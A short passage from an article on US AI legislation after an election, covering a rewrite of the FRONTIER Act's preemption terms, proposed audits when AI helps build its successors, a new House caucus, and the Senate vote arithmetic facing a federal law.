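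The election changed the terms of the override. On 19 November Trahan announced that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that federal rules would override only weaker state laws. She also wants audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

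A federal law is still unlikely soon. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats but normally need 60 votes to pass a bill, and Trump could veto it. Blocking a bill takes far fewer legislators than passing one, so Leading the Future's allies in safe seats may still prove useful. But blocking a federal law would also leave in force the state laws that the group's donors set out to replace.
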